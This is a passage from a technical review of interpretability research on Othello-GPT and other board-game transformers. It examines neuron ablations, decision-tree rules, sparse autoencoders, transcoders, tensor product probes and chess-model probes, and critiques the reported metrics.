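The replacement test involves many neurons at once. To test the rules themselves, Singh and colleagues checked whether they could remove one reason a move is legal while leaving another intact. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly picked one pattern as the target and used the other as the control.

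They used the trees to find every neuron whose rule matched the target pattern and set these neurons to zero. In a set of 500 games, they then compared positions that contained only the target with positions that contained only the control. If the neurons are specific to the target, zeroing them should lower the move's probability much more in the first group.

| Effect on the move | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
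|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score before the softmax | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases below 10% of original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Cases below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The last two columns leave out the central 4-by-4 area, where the results were less clear. Singh and colleagues suggest that neurons there share more of their behaviour.

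(The averages for all 60 squares can't give each square equal weight if they come from the same run. Even if the 12 inner squares never fell below 1%, an equal average with 48 squares at 7.7% would be 6.2%, not 5.8%. Squares that provided more positions may have counted for more.)

How specific the neurons look depends on the measure. Outside the central area, the move falls below 1% of its original probability about ten times as often in the target group as in the control group, but the average fall in probability is only twice as large. The paper's abstract describes the effect as about five to ten times stronger, which fits the stricter thresholds but not the average.

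Both results make sense if the ablation usually weakens a move without eliminating it. In about two thirds of the target cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Nanda reports that the natural logarithm of the probability is around −2 for legal moves in his examples and around −11 for illegal ones, so a fall of 1.85 covers only about a fifth of the gap. The ablation barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 99.8% for the outer squares, because the affected move usually became less likely than the other legal moves but remained more likely than the illegal ones.

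The ablation also reduced the move's probability in the control group, as expected if each neuron responds to a group of patterns. A neuron that is on when C0 is legal along either a diagonal or a row will match a query for the diagonal, so setting it to zero also lowers the probability of C0 when the move is legal along the row.

There are several possible reasons why the target moves kept so much of their probability:

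- The move may have been legal for another reason. The filter that Singh and colleagues describe excludes positions with the control pattern, but a third line could still make the same move legal.
- The trees may have missed some of the neurons that detect the target pattern, either because their rules are too complex or because their activation doesn't follow a rule closely.
- Layer 7 may have compensated by suppressing the move less.
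- Other parts of the network may also promote legal moves. Nanda found that the attention heads of layer 7 contributed substantially to the scores.

Singh and colleagues think the incomplete effect means they are missing other mechanisms. Lin and colleagues' measurements also suggest this. When they converted the stream after each layer directly into move scores, the scores of legal moves rose gradually over many layers. Illegal moves next to an occupied square also tended to score higher than other illegal moves, which could come from a cruder rule that checks only for a neighbouring disc.

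### A pattern is not a square

These neurons fit part of the single-neuron hypothesis very well. If the concept is "G1 is legal along one of these lines", hundreds of neurons detect it with an F1 above 0.99, and removing them lowers the probability of the right move. But no pattern seems to depend on a single neuron. Nanda could replace any neuron he tried without losing the prediction, and removing all the neurons that match a pattern usually leaves the move more probable than the illegal ones.

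The case is much weaker for the state of a single square. Suppose the pattern for neuron 1393 is present in 4% of positions, and E2 is mine in 40%. (These numbers are also made up.) If the neuron detected the pattern perfectly, E2 would be mine whenever the neuron was on, but the neuron would be off in nine out of ten positions where E2 is mine. Its F1 for "E2 is mine" would be 0.18, compared with 0.57 for a neuron that is always on.

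On average, the colour of the disc on a given square matters to about 53 of the 960 possible patterns. If neuron 1393 were removed, the model would lose one of the places where it uses the state of E2, but the neurons for other patterns involving E2 would still receive that state from the residual stream. The input weights show that neuron 1393 takes the states of the squares in its pattern from the stream, so it uses the board that earlier layers have worked out and doesn't store it.

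The neurons' outputs also mostly concern moves. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) breaks activations down into directions learned without labels. It finds that the MLP block of layer 5 writes many features of the form "B3 is legal", which directly raise that move's score, and that features for disc colour appear mainly in layers 1 to 4. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the stream after layer 5 accurately separate legal from illegal moves, but they haven't yet tested whether changing these directions changes the model's predictions.

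### What the trees leave out

1,135 of the neurons in layer 5 (55%) didn't reach an $R^2$ of 0.7. Singh and colleagues think these neurons probably take part in computations that are distributed or don't follow rules. That may be true of many of them, but a low score can also result from the limits of the trees.

The trees' most obvious limit is their depth of four questions. A path with four questions can fully specify a pattern of at most four squares, which means one or two discs to flip. Of the 960 possible patterns, 532 are this short. The other 428 involve at least five squares, so a neuron that detects one of them exactly would need a deeper tree. Long lines are less common in play, and a tree can often approximate them with fewer questions, so this probably doesn't account for most of the missing neurons. Four questions can also be too few for a neuron that responds to many short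 patterns, since the tree has to separate all of them.

Even for the 913 well-described neurons, an $R^2$ of 0.7 leaves up to 30% of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained. Some of that variation may be noise, but some could come from a second function that matters only in rare positions.

Fitting a separate tree to each neuron also can't detect a rule that only a combination of neurons follows. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying the trees to groups of neurons. In a model trained on 6-by-6 Othello, Zhang (2026) replaced the MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to do a block's job using features of which only a few are active at a time, and fitted a tree to each feature. In layer 0, 58.1% of the features had an F1 above 0.99. In Othello-GPT, trees describe single neurons less well in the early layers, so some early computations may follow simple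 rules that don't correspond to single neurons. But the two models and measures are too different for a direct comparison.

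## Sparse autoencoders and the search for one feature per square

Linear probes and decision trees depend on facts about the board that researchers chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of vectors from the activations alone. Researchers check afterwards what activates each vector.

In most language models, nobody has a list of the features an SAE should find, so it is hard to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Othello-GPT is a useful exception because the probes have already found directions that encode the board. If SAEs work as hoped, they should find these directions too.

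### Encoder, decoder and loss

The standard design, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe it, has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x*, here the 512 numbers of the residual stream, into one activation per feature. The decoder turns these back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

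$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the vector of one feature. The approximation $\hat{x}$ is therefore a sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector $b_d$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and pushes most features to zero at any given position. Without it, a dictionary with thousands of vectors could rebuild the same 512 numbers in many different ways. The constant λ sets the trade-off between low error and low activations. Each feature's vector must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening the vectors to match.

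Feature activations can't be negative, so "D4 is mine" and "D4 is theirs" need separate features even if their vectors point in opposite directions. A completely successful dictionary would have one feature for each of the 188 possible square states, active exactly when the square is in that state.

This would show that square states are units that someone could discover without knowing about the board. It wouldn't confirm the single-neuron hypothesis, because hundreds of neurons could write to one feature's vector, just as they could to a probe's direction.

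### Nine features out of 180

In 2024, a group of researchers tested this on an eight-layer Othello model they had trained. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream after layer 6 and graded each feature by its AUROC, the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with a given property than in a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they counted a feature above 0.9 as a good detector.

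Linear probes on the same activations reached that standard for 180 square states, three for each of the 60 playable squares, while the SAE had good detectors for nine square states. The probes did worse on the four centre squares, so their total is 180 rather than 188.

All nine features detected whether a square was empty, which depends only on the moves played. The best feature for a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs never flip. Away from the corners, the best was 0.83. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds and kept finding detectors for the same kinds of squares, mostly those around the centre and the corners.

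The experiment had some weaknesses. The model's top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for Othello-GPT, and the linear probes were wrong on 10% of squares. The SAE also used the same weights for its encoder and decoder. With separate weights and SAEs trained on earlier layers, the count rose from nine to 33. The weaker model probably wasn't the main problem, since another team reported very similar results from SAEs trained on the original Othello-GPT after layer 6.

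One feature that failed as a single-square detector was still easy to interpret. It was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and less active when the neighbouring line from E2 to E6 did. So the SAE may have found meaningful features that the search for single-square features was bound to miss.

The researchers didn't grade the model's MLP neurons by the same standard, so we know that the SAE did far worse than probes, but not whether it did better or worse than the neurons.

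### Board features without a count

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a more favourable account. It uses a smaller Othello model, with a 128-number residual stream and six layers numbered from 0, so layer 5, where it finds legal-move features, is the last. It trains a dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention and MLP block, so each dictionary describes only what one block adds to the stream. The features include "F1 is theirs", "E2 is mine" and "C3 is empty", and the paper concludes that dictionaries find every type of feature that probes had found.

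Finding every type is much easier than finding every square, and the paper doesn't report how many squares have a feature. Its standard for labels is also loose, because they are based only on the 2,048 positions, out of 1.2 million, where a feature is most active. Even if F1 is theirs in all of them, the feature might be off in most of the positions where F1 is theirs. Neuron 1393 would pass the same test for "D1 is theirs", although it detects a diagonal.

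The paper's main example is the most active feature in the attention output of layer 2 for one position, which represented the states of six squares. The three largest contributions to its activation came from layer-1 features at three different moves, which represented one, two and three of the squares. Together they supplied only a small part of the activation, and most of the rest came from features with the same or nearly the same meaning. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of redundancy in Othello models.

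Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared SAEs with linear probes at every layer of an eight-layer model. They trained SAEs with ten random seeds, picked the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 and mapped which squares these features detected. The features detected mainly corners and edges after layer 0, and central squares became more prominent after layers 1 and 3 (the paper itself numbers layers from 1). They conclude that SAEs separate the model's features more clearly than probes do.

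Their maps don't support this very well because they measure different things. The map for the probes counts the MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe's direction for "this square is mine". If the count is similar for every square, the neurons aren't strongly concentrated on particular squares. That isn't evidence against the probes, which read all the squares accurately.

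An AUROC of 0.7 is also a low threshold. If a square is equally likely to be filled at any point in the game, a feature that only tracks the move number predicts whether that square is empty with an AUROC of about 0.83. The clock neurons described earlier might therefore qualify as board features.

Du and colleagues also report features for stable discs, which no later move can flip. These features appeared mostly after layers 1 to 3 and differed between training runs. The labels are only approximate, because they mark every edge disc next to a stable disc as stable. A white disc next to a black corner gets this label, but Black can sometimes capture it by playing on its other side. For corners, "stable" just means "occupied". Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may be responding to simpler facts about edges and corners.

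### A full board needs many active features

SAEs work best if only a few features are active at a time. This is plausible for text, because a sentence involves very few of the topics a language model can represent. On an Othello board, every square always has a state, so a code with one feature per square state has 64 active features at every position.

The constant vector $b_d$ can reduce this number. If it represents an empty board, the SAE needs active features only for the discs. The number of discs averages 34 over moves 1 to 59 and reaches 63 at the end. The model also represents the last move, the discs that move flipped and the legal next moves, which need their own features.

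Measurements on the six-layer model agree with this. In its later MLP blocks, the average number of active features sometimes approached 128, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this with 10 to 20 active features for a 512-dimensional layer of a language model. About three quarters of the features in each dictionary were never or almost never active. Close to half of the remaining 256 or so could be active at once.

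Some of this density may come from the training. The paper says its sparsity penalty was probably too weak, since the reconstructions were nearly perfect. A stronger penalty would have left fewer features active, but it could also have changed what they mean.

### How the penalty can favour combinations

For example, suppose the stream has two perpendicular directions, one for "D4 is mine" and one for "E5 is mine". The value $x_1$ along the first direction is 1 when D4 is mine and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is the corresponding value for E5. The two squares usually match.

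One dictionary has a feature for each of two squares, and these features are perpendicular unit vectors. A second dictionary has the same two features plus a joint feature, a unit vector halfway between them. When both squares are "mine", the first dictionary needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. The second can rebuild the same point with a single activation of √2, or about 1.41, because that is the length of the two vectors' sum.

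| Which squares are mine | Share of positions | Penalty, separate features | Penalty, with joint feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 2 | 1.41 |
| Only D4 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Only E5 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so only the penalty separates them, and it is 23% lower with the joint feature. An SAE's encoder can compute the second code exactly:

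$$f_{\text{joint}} = \text{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)), \quad f_{D4} = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_{E5} = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The feature that has D4's own direction is now on only when D4 is mine and E5 isn't. That happens in a fifth of the positions where D4 is mine, so its F1 for "D4 is mine" is 0.33. The joint feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. No single feature detects D4 perfectly, even though the activations contain a perfect direction for it. But if we predict "D4 is mine" whenever either feature is on, we are right every time.

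This can happen even if the squares match no more often than chance. If they were independent and each was "mine" half the time, the joint feature would reduce the average penalty from 1 to 0.85. But a dictionary has far fewer entries than there are combinations of squares, so frequent combinations are the most likely to get an entry.

Joseph Bloom, who co-wrote a software library for training SAEs, made the same argument about Othello. He noted that the penalty biases SAEs towards local codes, so an SAE could learn features for combinations such as "A and B" even when the model represents A on its own. In that case, he expected small groups of SAE features to predict the board state well together, and he suggested testing this with probes that use only a few features.

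### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues developed two scores that help test this prediction. Both treat each feature as a yes/no detector that is on when its activation exceeds a fraction *t* of its maximum. The researchers tried values of *t* from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best.

**Coverage** measures how well single features detect single properties. For each property *g* in a list *G*, such as "D4 is mine", one finds the feature with the highest F1, then averages these scores over the list:

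$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(f_i; g)$$

**Board reconstruction** measures how well all the features work together, in three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, list for each feature the square states that are true in at least 95% of the positions where it is on.
2. On another 1,000 games, take all the features that are on at a given position and predict every square state on their lists.
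3. Compute the F1 of the predicted board against the real one, and average over positions.

In the two-square example, the best single feature for each square has an F1 of 0.89, so coverage is 0.89, but reconstruction is perfect.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each. They did the same for a chess model with the same architecture, trained on 16 million human games. They took activations from the residual stream after the sixth layer (layer 5 when counting from 0), using only positions where White was about to move. The Othello scores cover "mine" and "theirs" but not "empty". The table gives the best score any SAE reached on each measure, so the coverage and reconstruction scores may come from different SAEs.

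| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(An appendix gives lower scores for the best chess SAEs, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.)

Together, the SAE features capture most of the Othello board, reconstructing it almost as well as linear probes do. The low scores on a random network show that the features aren't just recovering the board from traces of the moves. But single features are much worse at detecting single squares. Karvonen and colleagues explain the gap by noting that many features precisely detect a configuration of several squares. Bloom expected this, although Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction uses every active feature rather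 than a small group.

The Othello coverage of 0.52 is probably too low, however. Cao and colleagues used the same evaluation code and report that it divides by all 192 square states, including the 64 "empty" states that it doesn't score. The highest possible coverage would then be 128/192, or 0.667, and 0.52 would correspond to an average F1 of 0.78 over the 128 states that it does score.

The random network's score supports this correction. On average, a given square is mine in about 27% of positions, so a feature that was always on would have an F1 of about 0.42. The published score of 0.27 is well below that, which would be odd for the best of thousands of features. After the correction it becomes 0.41, almost the same as for a feature that is always on. (The linear probe's 0.99 is above 0.667, so its score must use a different denominator.)

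The average coverage of 0.78 is much higher than the nine good detectors in the first experiment would suggest. But coverage could vary widely between squares, and Karvonen and colleagues don't report how many square states had a nearly perfect feature. They also don't report coverage for the MLP neurons. If that was also around 0.78, the SAE features would have added nothing about single squares beyond what the neurons already showed.

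### The choice of architecture

The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so an SAE can reduce its loss by making all of them slightly too small. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstructions were about 20% too small for Othello and about 2% for chess.

One proposed fix, *p*-annealing, replaces the sparsity penalty with $\sum_i f_i^{\,p}$ and lowers *p* from 1 to 0.2 during training. With *p* = 0.2, an activation of 1.41 adds only 1.07 to the penalty, so the penalty comes close to counting active features. Gated SAEs address the same problem by computing separately which features are on and how active they are. TopK SAEs don't need a sparsity penalty because they keep the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero.

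None of these changes removes the advantage of joint features. With *p* = 0.2, the joint feature in the example lowers the average penalty from 1 to 0.63, a larger reduction than before. A TopK SAE limited to one active feature could reconstruct all four cases with the joint feature, but not with separate ones. Yet *p*-annealing improved coverage in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, so joint features can't be the only reason for low coverage. Errors in how large activations are, or in which features are active, probably contribute too.

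Cao and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) architectures on Othello-GPT's layer-5 activations, each with 8,192 features. With default settings, the average number of active features ranged from 33 to 1,808, so they made the comparison fairer by choosing versions with averages between 184 and 260. Five of the eight SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues.

Even with similar sparsity, the reconstruction score ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The model was the same in every case, so the differences must come from the SAEs and how they were trained. Someone who had tried only the worst of them might have concluded that layer 5 represents less than half of the board. (The comparison between architectures isn't perfectly clean, since the five older SAEs used the raw activations and the three new ones used rescaled activations.)

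Coverage was low across all the settings tested. The highest values were near 0.5, or about 0.75 after correcting for the missing "empty" states. These SAEs had about 219 active features on average, more than three times the 64 needed for a code with one feature per square state. They had enough room for such a code, but none of the training methods produced it.

### Transcoders on a smaller board

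An SAE trained on the residual stream describes what the stream contains, but not how the model computed it. Transcoders help explain the computation because they predict an MLP block's output from its input.

In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs on a model of 6-by-6 Othello with six layers and a 128-number residual stream. Each transcoder had 8,192 features, of which about 25 were active at a time. They used the JumpReLU activation function, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Zhang chose it over TopK, which fixes the number of active features, because a fixed number adds noise in simple positions where fewer would be enough.

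The transcoders preserved the model's behaviour very well. For a position with *k* legal moves, Zhang measured the share of the model's top *k* predictions that were legal. This was 99.62% for the original model and between 99.3% and 99.6% with the transcoders. Zhang's decision trees, which use yes/no facts about the game, describe first-layer features much better than last-layer features.

| Features with a tree F1 above 0.99 | Layer 0 | Layer 5 |
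|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | 58.1% | 1.8% |
| SAEs | 35.8% | 6.8% |

These percentages measure how many features follow a simple rule, not how many detect a square. In layer 0, the rule can be as simple as "the last move was B3", which the input gives directly. This trend doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that rule-based neurons in Othello-GPT are most common in layers 5 and 6, because layer 5 is the last layer of Zhang's model and so is more comparable to layer 7 of Othello-GPT. Neurons in that layer adjust the scores of moves that earlier layers have promoted.

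Zhang argues that the sparse features show how much superposition had limited earlier work on neurons. Singh and colleagues' trees reached an $R^2$ of about 0.8 on raw neurons, while Zhang's reached an F1 above 0.99. These scores aren't comparable, because F1 depends only on whether a neuron is on, while $R^2$ also depends on how active it is. The 610 pattern neurons described earlier also passed 0.99 without a sparse dictionary.

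The thesis gives two explanations for the features that no tree describes well. The first is that the difficulty must lie in the model's own representations, because the transcoders are nearly lossless and so insufficient training can't be to blame. This doesn't follow, because accuracy alone can't show that a dictionary has found the model's own units. In the two-square example, both dictionaries are lossless but have different features.

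The second explanation is that the list of facts was incomplete. Zhang compared single trees with random forests, which combine many trees and can express more complicated rules. A single tree was enough for over 70% of features, while 13% to 20% lacked suitable facts on the list. (The 70% figure must be based on a looser standard than an F1 of 0.99, which only 58.1% of features reached even in layer 0.) If so, some of the remaining features may have a clear meaning that the list doesn't cover.

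Zhang also changed individual features and checked the effect on the model's predictions. His six experiments covered the identity of moves, the board and the history of the game. He concludes that the features drive predictions and don't merely correlate with the board. The experiments are good evidence that the features affect predictions, but a joint feature for two squares could pass the same test, because changing it would change the state of both.

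### Does the method fail, or does the model lack such features?

The probes found a direction for nearly every square state, and an SAE trained on the same stream should be able to find those directions too. Yet even the best SAEs lack an accurate feature for some squares, and this is clearly due partly to the SAE method. The absence of an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent something.

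But the model may also contain real combinations, such as the vectors that the pattern neurons write to the stream. An SAE feature for a line of discs could correspond to one or more of these neurons, or it could be a product of the sparsity penalty. We can't tell which from the feature alone, because the SAE in the two-square example produces joint features even though the stream contains only separate ones.

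The 2024 experiment also found more single-square SAE features in earlier layers, although probes are usually more accurate in later ones. Perhaps the square states remain readable in later layers but account for less of the variation in the residual stream, because the model is by then mostly representing legal moves. An SAE reduces its error most by reconstructing whatever varies most, so it may miss a small but readable signal. A linear probe can still find that signal because it is trained on labels for the square states.

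A control experiment could help separate these explanations. For each real board, one could add up the probe's vectors for the 64 square states and train an SAE on these artificial activations, which contain only the individual square states. If the SAE still learned mostly combinations, the sparsity penalty would be the likely cause. If it recovered single squares from the artificial activations but not from the real ones, something else in Othello-GPT's stream must be responsible. One could then add candidates one at a time, such as vectors for legal moves or the outputs of the pattern neurons, until the single-square features disappeared.

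## Structure shared by the directions, in Othello and in other games

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both describe Othello-GPT's board as a list of directions, and a full list has 192, one for each state of each square. "C3 is mine" and "C3 is theirs" share a square, while "C3 is mine" and "F6 is mine" share a state. A linear probe doesn't use this overlap and learns 512 separate weights for each direction. If the model builds these directions from shared parts, a shorter description might capture the board better than the full list.

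### Square vectors, state vectors and a binding matrix

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* looks for shared parts with a new kind of probe. It is based on tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for neural networks to represent which item fills which role. In Othello, the squares are the roles and the three states are the items. Every square *s* has a vector $r_s$, and every state *c* has a vector $f_c$. To bind a square to a state, one multiplies each entry of the first vector by each entry of the second, which gives a small table of numbers. The sum of the tables for all 64 squares is the binding matrix:

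$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^\top$$

Here $y(s)$ is the state of square *s*. To read a square, one computes a score for each state and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^\top B f_c$$

Take a board with only two squares, P and Q, and let $r_P = (1, 0)$ and $r_Q = (0, 1)$. Let the state vectors be (1, 1) for "mine", (1, −1) for "theirs" and (−1, 0) for "empty", so that the first number separates occupied squares from empty ones and the second separates mine from theirs. If P is mine and Q is empty, the binding matrix is

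$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

| Score | mine | theirs | empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Q | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The highest score gives the correct answer for both squares. To put one of my discs on Q, we subtract Q's old table and add the new one. The bottom row becomes (1, 1), and the scores for P stay the same.

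Nobody can look up the binding matrix *B* in Othello-GPT, so the probe has to learn to compute it. Training adjusts the square vectors, the state vectors and a set of weights *M* that turns the 512 numbers of the residual stream into *B*. Each score is still a weighted sum of those 512 numbers, so a tensor product probe is a linear probe that must build its 192 directions from 64 square vectors, three state vectors and *M*.

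### How much the probe can be compressed

The tensor product probe uses 52 numbers per square and two per state. It has 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. Cao and colleagues trained both kinds on activations after layer 5 from the same 20,000 games. The tensor product probe read the board with 99.20% accuracy and the linear one with 99.37%, so the tensor product probe made about a quarter more errors.

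Each state needs at least two numbers. With only one, a square's three scores would be the same number multiplied by three fixed values, so the state with the middle value could never score highest.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also checked whether any compression method would do as well. They approximated the weights of the trained linear probes as closely as possible using only *k* independent directions, a method known as truncated singular value decomposition.

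| Probe | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52 and 2 dimensions | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear, cut to 80 directions | 56,320 | 85% |
| Linear, cut to 120 directions | 84,480 | 99% |

They take this as a sign that the tensor product probe captures more than a low-rank approximation. The comparison is a little unfair, because they cut the linear probes down after training but trained the tensor product probe at its final size. The tensor product probe can also use up to 52 × 2 = 104 independent directions, compared with 80 for the low-rank probe with about as many weights.

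A bigger problem is that high accuracy with few weights doesn't show that Othello-GPT itself builds its directions from shared parts. In one of their own control experiments, they gave every combination of square and state a random vector of 512 numbers and encoded each real board as the sum of its 64 vectors. This code has no shared parts, yet a tensor product probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy. This is probably because *M* can be any linear map. If the 192 vectors are linearly independent, some *M* will turn each of them into whatever table the probe needs.

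### A local or a distributed code, depending on the probe

If square vectors have 64 numbers, each square can have its own coordinate, as P and Q do in the example. Each row of the binding matrix then describes one square, so the code is local. A probe of this size can reproduce any set of linear probes, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that its directions matched those of their separately trained linear probes almost perfectly.

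The 64 square vectors can't all be at right angles in fewer than 64 dimensions. Each square is then spread over several rows, and each row helps encode several squares, so the code is distributed and uses superposition. The directions still closely matched the linear probes at 56 dimensions.

A rough calculation shows why this reduces accuracy so little. Suppose every square is either +1 or −1 at random, and the 64 square vectors are spread evenly over 52 dimensions. Reading one square returns 52/64 = 0.81 of its true value plus interference from the other 63. The interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19}$, or about 0.39. It flips the sign of the reading only when it exceeds 0.81 in the wrong direction, which happens about 2% of the time.

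Both cases use the same stream and differ only in the size of the probe, so whether the code inside the probe is local or distributed is not evidence about Othello-GPT's neurons.

### The geometry of the square vectors

The similarities between square vectors are better evidence for shared structure. The probe was given no information about which squares are adjacent. For each square, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg took as many of the most similar square vectors as the square has neighbours on the board (three for a corner, eight in the interior). About 60% of these vectors belonged to true neighbours, compared with about 10% for a random choice. Most of the rest belonged to squares on the same row, column or diagonal.

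They also grouped all 2,016 pairs of squares by how many rows and columns apart the squares are, and predicted each pair's cosine similarity from its group's average.

| Probe trained on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, random vectors | 0.24 |
| Boards with independent random squares | 0.03 |

The last value is what we would expect by chance, since 63 group averages fitted to 2,016 unrelated numbers would explain about 3% of their variation. The middle one shows that some of the geometry comes from the game, because the probe learns similar vectors for squares that often hold the same colour, however the board is encoded. The gap between 0.24 and 0.54 must come from Othello-GPT's activations. Neurons such as 421, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" together, could contribute to this gap, but the study doesn't trace the geometry to any part of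 the network.

However, the model doesn't fully determine these similarities. In the two-square example, we could change Q's vector to (0.6, 0.8) and the bottom row of the binding matrix to (−2, −0.75). This would leave all six scores the same but raise the cosine similarity between P and Q from 0 to 0.6. In practice, Cao and colleagues found that an angle between their probe's state vectors was 131° in one training run and 105° in another, with no change in accuracy. The comparison with the control probes is still informative if training favours similar solutions in every case, but the 0.54 figure depends on the probe's training as well as on Othello-GPT.

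The tensor product probe can also be used to edit the model's representation of the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg changed one square's table in the binding matrix, converted the change into a vector in the stream and added it at every layer. In 1,000 test cases, the model's predictions then matched the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares. Ordinary linear probes did about as well. For both kinds of probe, the researchers tried a range of edit strengths on each test case. The edits confirm that the directions affect the model's predictions, but can't show that the model assembles them from square and state vectors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg say they do not claim that Othello-GPT computes tensor products or has separate parts for squares and states.

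### The same board in two sets of directions

A different way to look for shared structure is to train one model on two games. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, did this with transformers that have Othello-GPT's number of layers and stream size. They combined ordinary Othello with three variants:

- NoMidFlip, where a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the captured line
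- DelFlank, where captured discs disappear, and the starting position and the rule for legal moves also differ
- Iago, which is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled

The researchers trained separate linear probes for each game in a mixed model. The probes' directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Editing the board in one game with the other game's vectors worked almost as well as using the matching vectors, so the model doesn't keep a separate board for each set of rules.

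The more often Othello and NoMidFlip leave different discs on a square, the less similar that square's directions are in the two games. By the last layer, this frequency explained 95% of the variation in similarity. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical, as one would expect, since both games leave the same squares empty after the same moves.

The cosine similarity between the directions for Iago and those for ordinary Othello was about 0.03, no higher than for unrelated vectors. But after the best possible rotation of one set onto the other, it rose to 0.98. The baseline for this comparison is about 0.68, because a rotation in 512 dimensions is flexible enough to align even random sets of directions that closely.

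Chawla and colleagues also ran a test without probes. They fitted a single rotation to the model's activations on matching games from the two versions, pooling all layers. Then they gave the model ordinary games, rotated the activations after one layer and let the remaining layers run. The model predicted the right moves in Iago's scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly, and the same rotation worked after any of the first seven layers. After the last layer, it worked at the start of a game but got worse as the game went on, probably because no layers remained to use the rotated board.

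A single network can represent "D4 is mine" along two nearly perpendicular directions, and which one it uses depends only on what the moves are called. This is a strong argument against explanations that depend on individual coordinates of the residual stream.

The result's meaning for neurons is less clear, because their input weights can't rotate from one game to the next. If a neuron like 1393, which responds to the states of three squares on a diagonal, has weights that match the directions for ordinary Othello, those squares will hardly affect it in Iago. The mixed model must then have other neurons for this diagonal in Iago, or neurons that respond to different squares in the two games. Chawla and colleagues didn't examine single neurons, so either is possible. They also trained each model only once.

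### More states than dimensions: chess

A chess model has more to encode in its residual stream than an Othello model, because each square can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. As in Othello, the probes label each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes identified the contents of squares with 99.1% accuracy in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in models with random weights.

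Separating the 13 possible states of a chess square takes 12 independent numbers. That makes 768 for the board, or 736 without pawns on the first and last rows, where they can't stand. The chess model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so the model, unlike Othello-GPT, can't give all these states independent directions. The directions must overlap or share parts.

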